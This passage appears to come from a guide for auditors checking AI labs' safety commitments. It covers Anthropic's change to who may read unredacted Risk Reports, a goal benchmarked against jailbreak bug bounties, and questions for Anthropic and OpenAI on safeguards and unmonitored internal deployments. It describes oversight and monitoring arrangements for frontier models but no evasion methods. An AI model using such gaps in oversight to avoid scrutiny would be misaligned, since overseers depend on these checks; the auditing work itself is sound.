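Anthropic's policy lets it remove sensitive passages from the public version of a Risk Report. Employees who can read the full text can object if the company has cut something outsiders need to judge the danger. This check matters because Anthropic must get an outside review if it makes significant cuts to a report that covers its most capable class of models.

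On 8 July 2026 Anthropic reduced the number of employees who must receive the full text. This isn't one of the ten commitments in the table, but it supports row A8, since employees can't report an omission they can't see. One old row becomes two new ones:

| Row | Commitment | In force |
|---|---|---|
| Old | Share fully unredacted Risk Reports with all regular-clearance staff | Until 7 July 2026 |
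| New, first | Share them with "at least 200" employees | From 8 July 2026 |
| New, second | Share "minimally-redacted" reports with all regular-clearance staff | From 8 July 2026 |

An auditor covering the whole of 2026 needs a different test for each period. For the February report, she compares the list of regular-clearance staff with the list of people who could open the full document. A single missing group would be a breach. For the August report, she checks that at least 200 people had access to the full text, then compares it with the staff version to see whether the cuts were minimal.

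If she used the July wording for the whole year, she could pass a February report that had gone to 300 people when every regular-clearance employee should have received it. If she used the old wording throughout, she would wrongly find a breach in August.

Anthropic promises a Risk Report every three to six months. If it published none between the February and August reports, the gap could be just under or just over the six-month limit, depending on the exact dates.

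Anthropic has a sensible reason for the change, since some information that matters to the risk assessment is too sensitive for everyone in a fast-growing company to read. Still, the change could weaken the check. Suppose one employee in a hundred would recognize a badly chosen cut and report it. Among 2,000 readers, about twenty would speak up. Among 200 chosen at random, two would on average, and there is a 13% chance (0.99^200) that nobody would. Anthropic could instead pick the employees who understand the risks best, which would make the check stronger than this, or those least likely to complain, which would make it weaker.

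The August report has a section on changes to the policy since the previous Risk Report, including changes to redactions. This makes the auditor's work easier, though she should check the section for omissions against the policy's changelog.

A firm can remove a goal from its list. Row A4 began as a goal in Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of planned safety work. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company met the goal on 6 October 2026, almost three months early, and removed it from the Roadmap on 19 October. The updates page keeps the goal's original wording, which is good practice.

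Anthropic's goal was to match or exceed the combined ability of all the participants in its bug bounty (a scheme that pays outsiders who get past its filters), with a focus on chemical and biological weapons. The company compared its new system with bounties it ran against its biological weapons filters between 20 April and 11 September. The auditor should ask whether any comparison covered chemical weapons, and whether Anthropic counted participants from before April. If it did neither, it met a narrower goal than the one it set.

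### Questions before signing the scope

An auditor should get written answers to these questions and attach them to the contract. For Anthropic:

- Which document is your safety framework under Illinois law? If it's the separate compliance framework, which promises in the Responsible Scaling Policy does it leave out?
- Which part of the policy did you activate in November 2026, on what date, and which commitments apply as a result?
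- Who decides which procedural commitments are the "main" ones, and can the reviewer add to them? Will you publish the review?
- Which safeguards described in the August Risk Report have you changed since, and where did you record the changes?
- Who could read the unredacted reports in February and in August?
- Where are your rules for handling an incident caused by one of your models?
- Have you made promises outside these documents? Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, has a section on voluntary actions, for example. Which of them are in scope?

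For OpenAI:

- Which version of the Preparedness Framework applied on each day of the audit period, and when will the rewritten one take effect?
- Who is responsible for the framework? Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, covers a report that you disbanded the team in July, which you dispute. Who did its work in August?
- Where are your exact commitments on model weights, incidents, staff reports and changes to the framework?
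- Does High cyber capability trigger the extra safeguards by itself? For each model you have treated as High since February, when did you assess its autonomy?
- Which internal deployments have no monitoring, and who approved that?
- You wrote on 7 August, in OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that you couldn't rule out Critical capability in Astra. You restarted your largest training run on 28 August and declared Astra Critical on 1 September. Which safeguards did the framework require during those weeks, and were they in place?
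- Will you move the practices in the November post into the framework? If not, will you let the auditor test them anyway?
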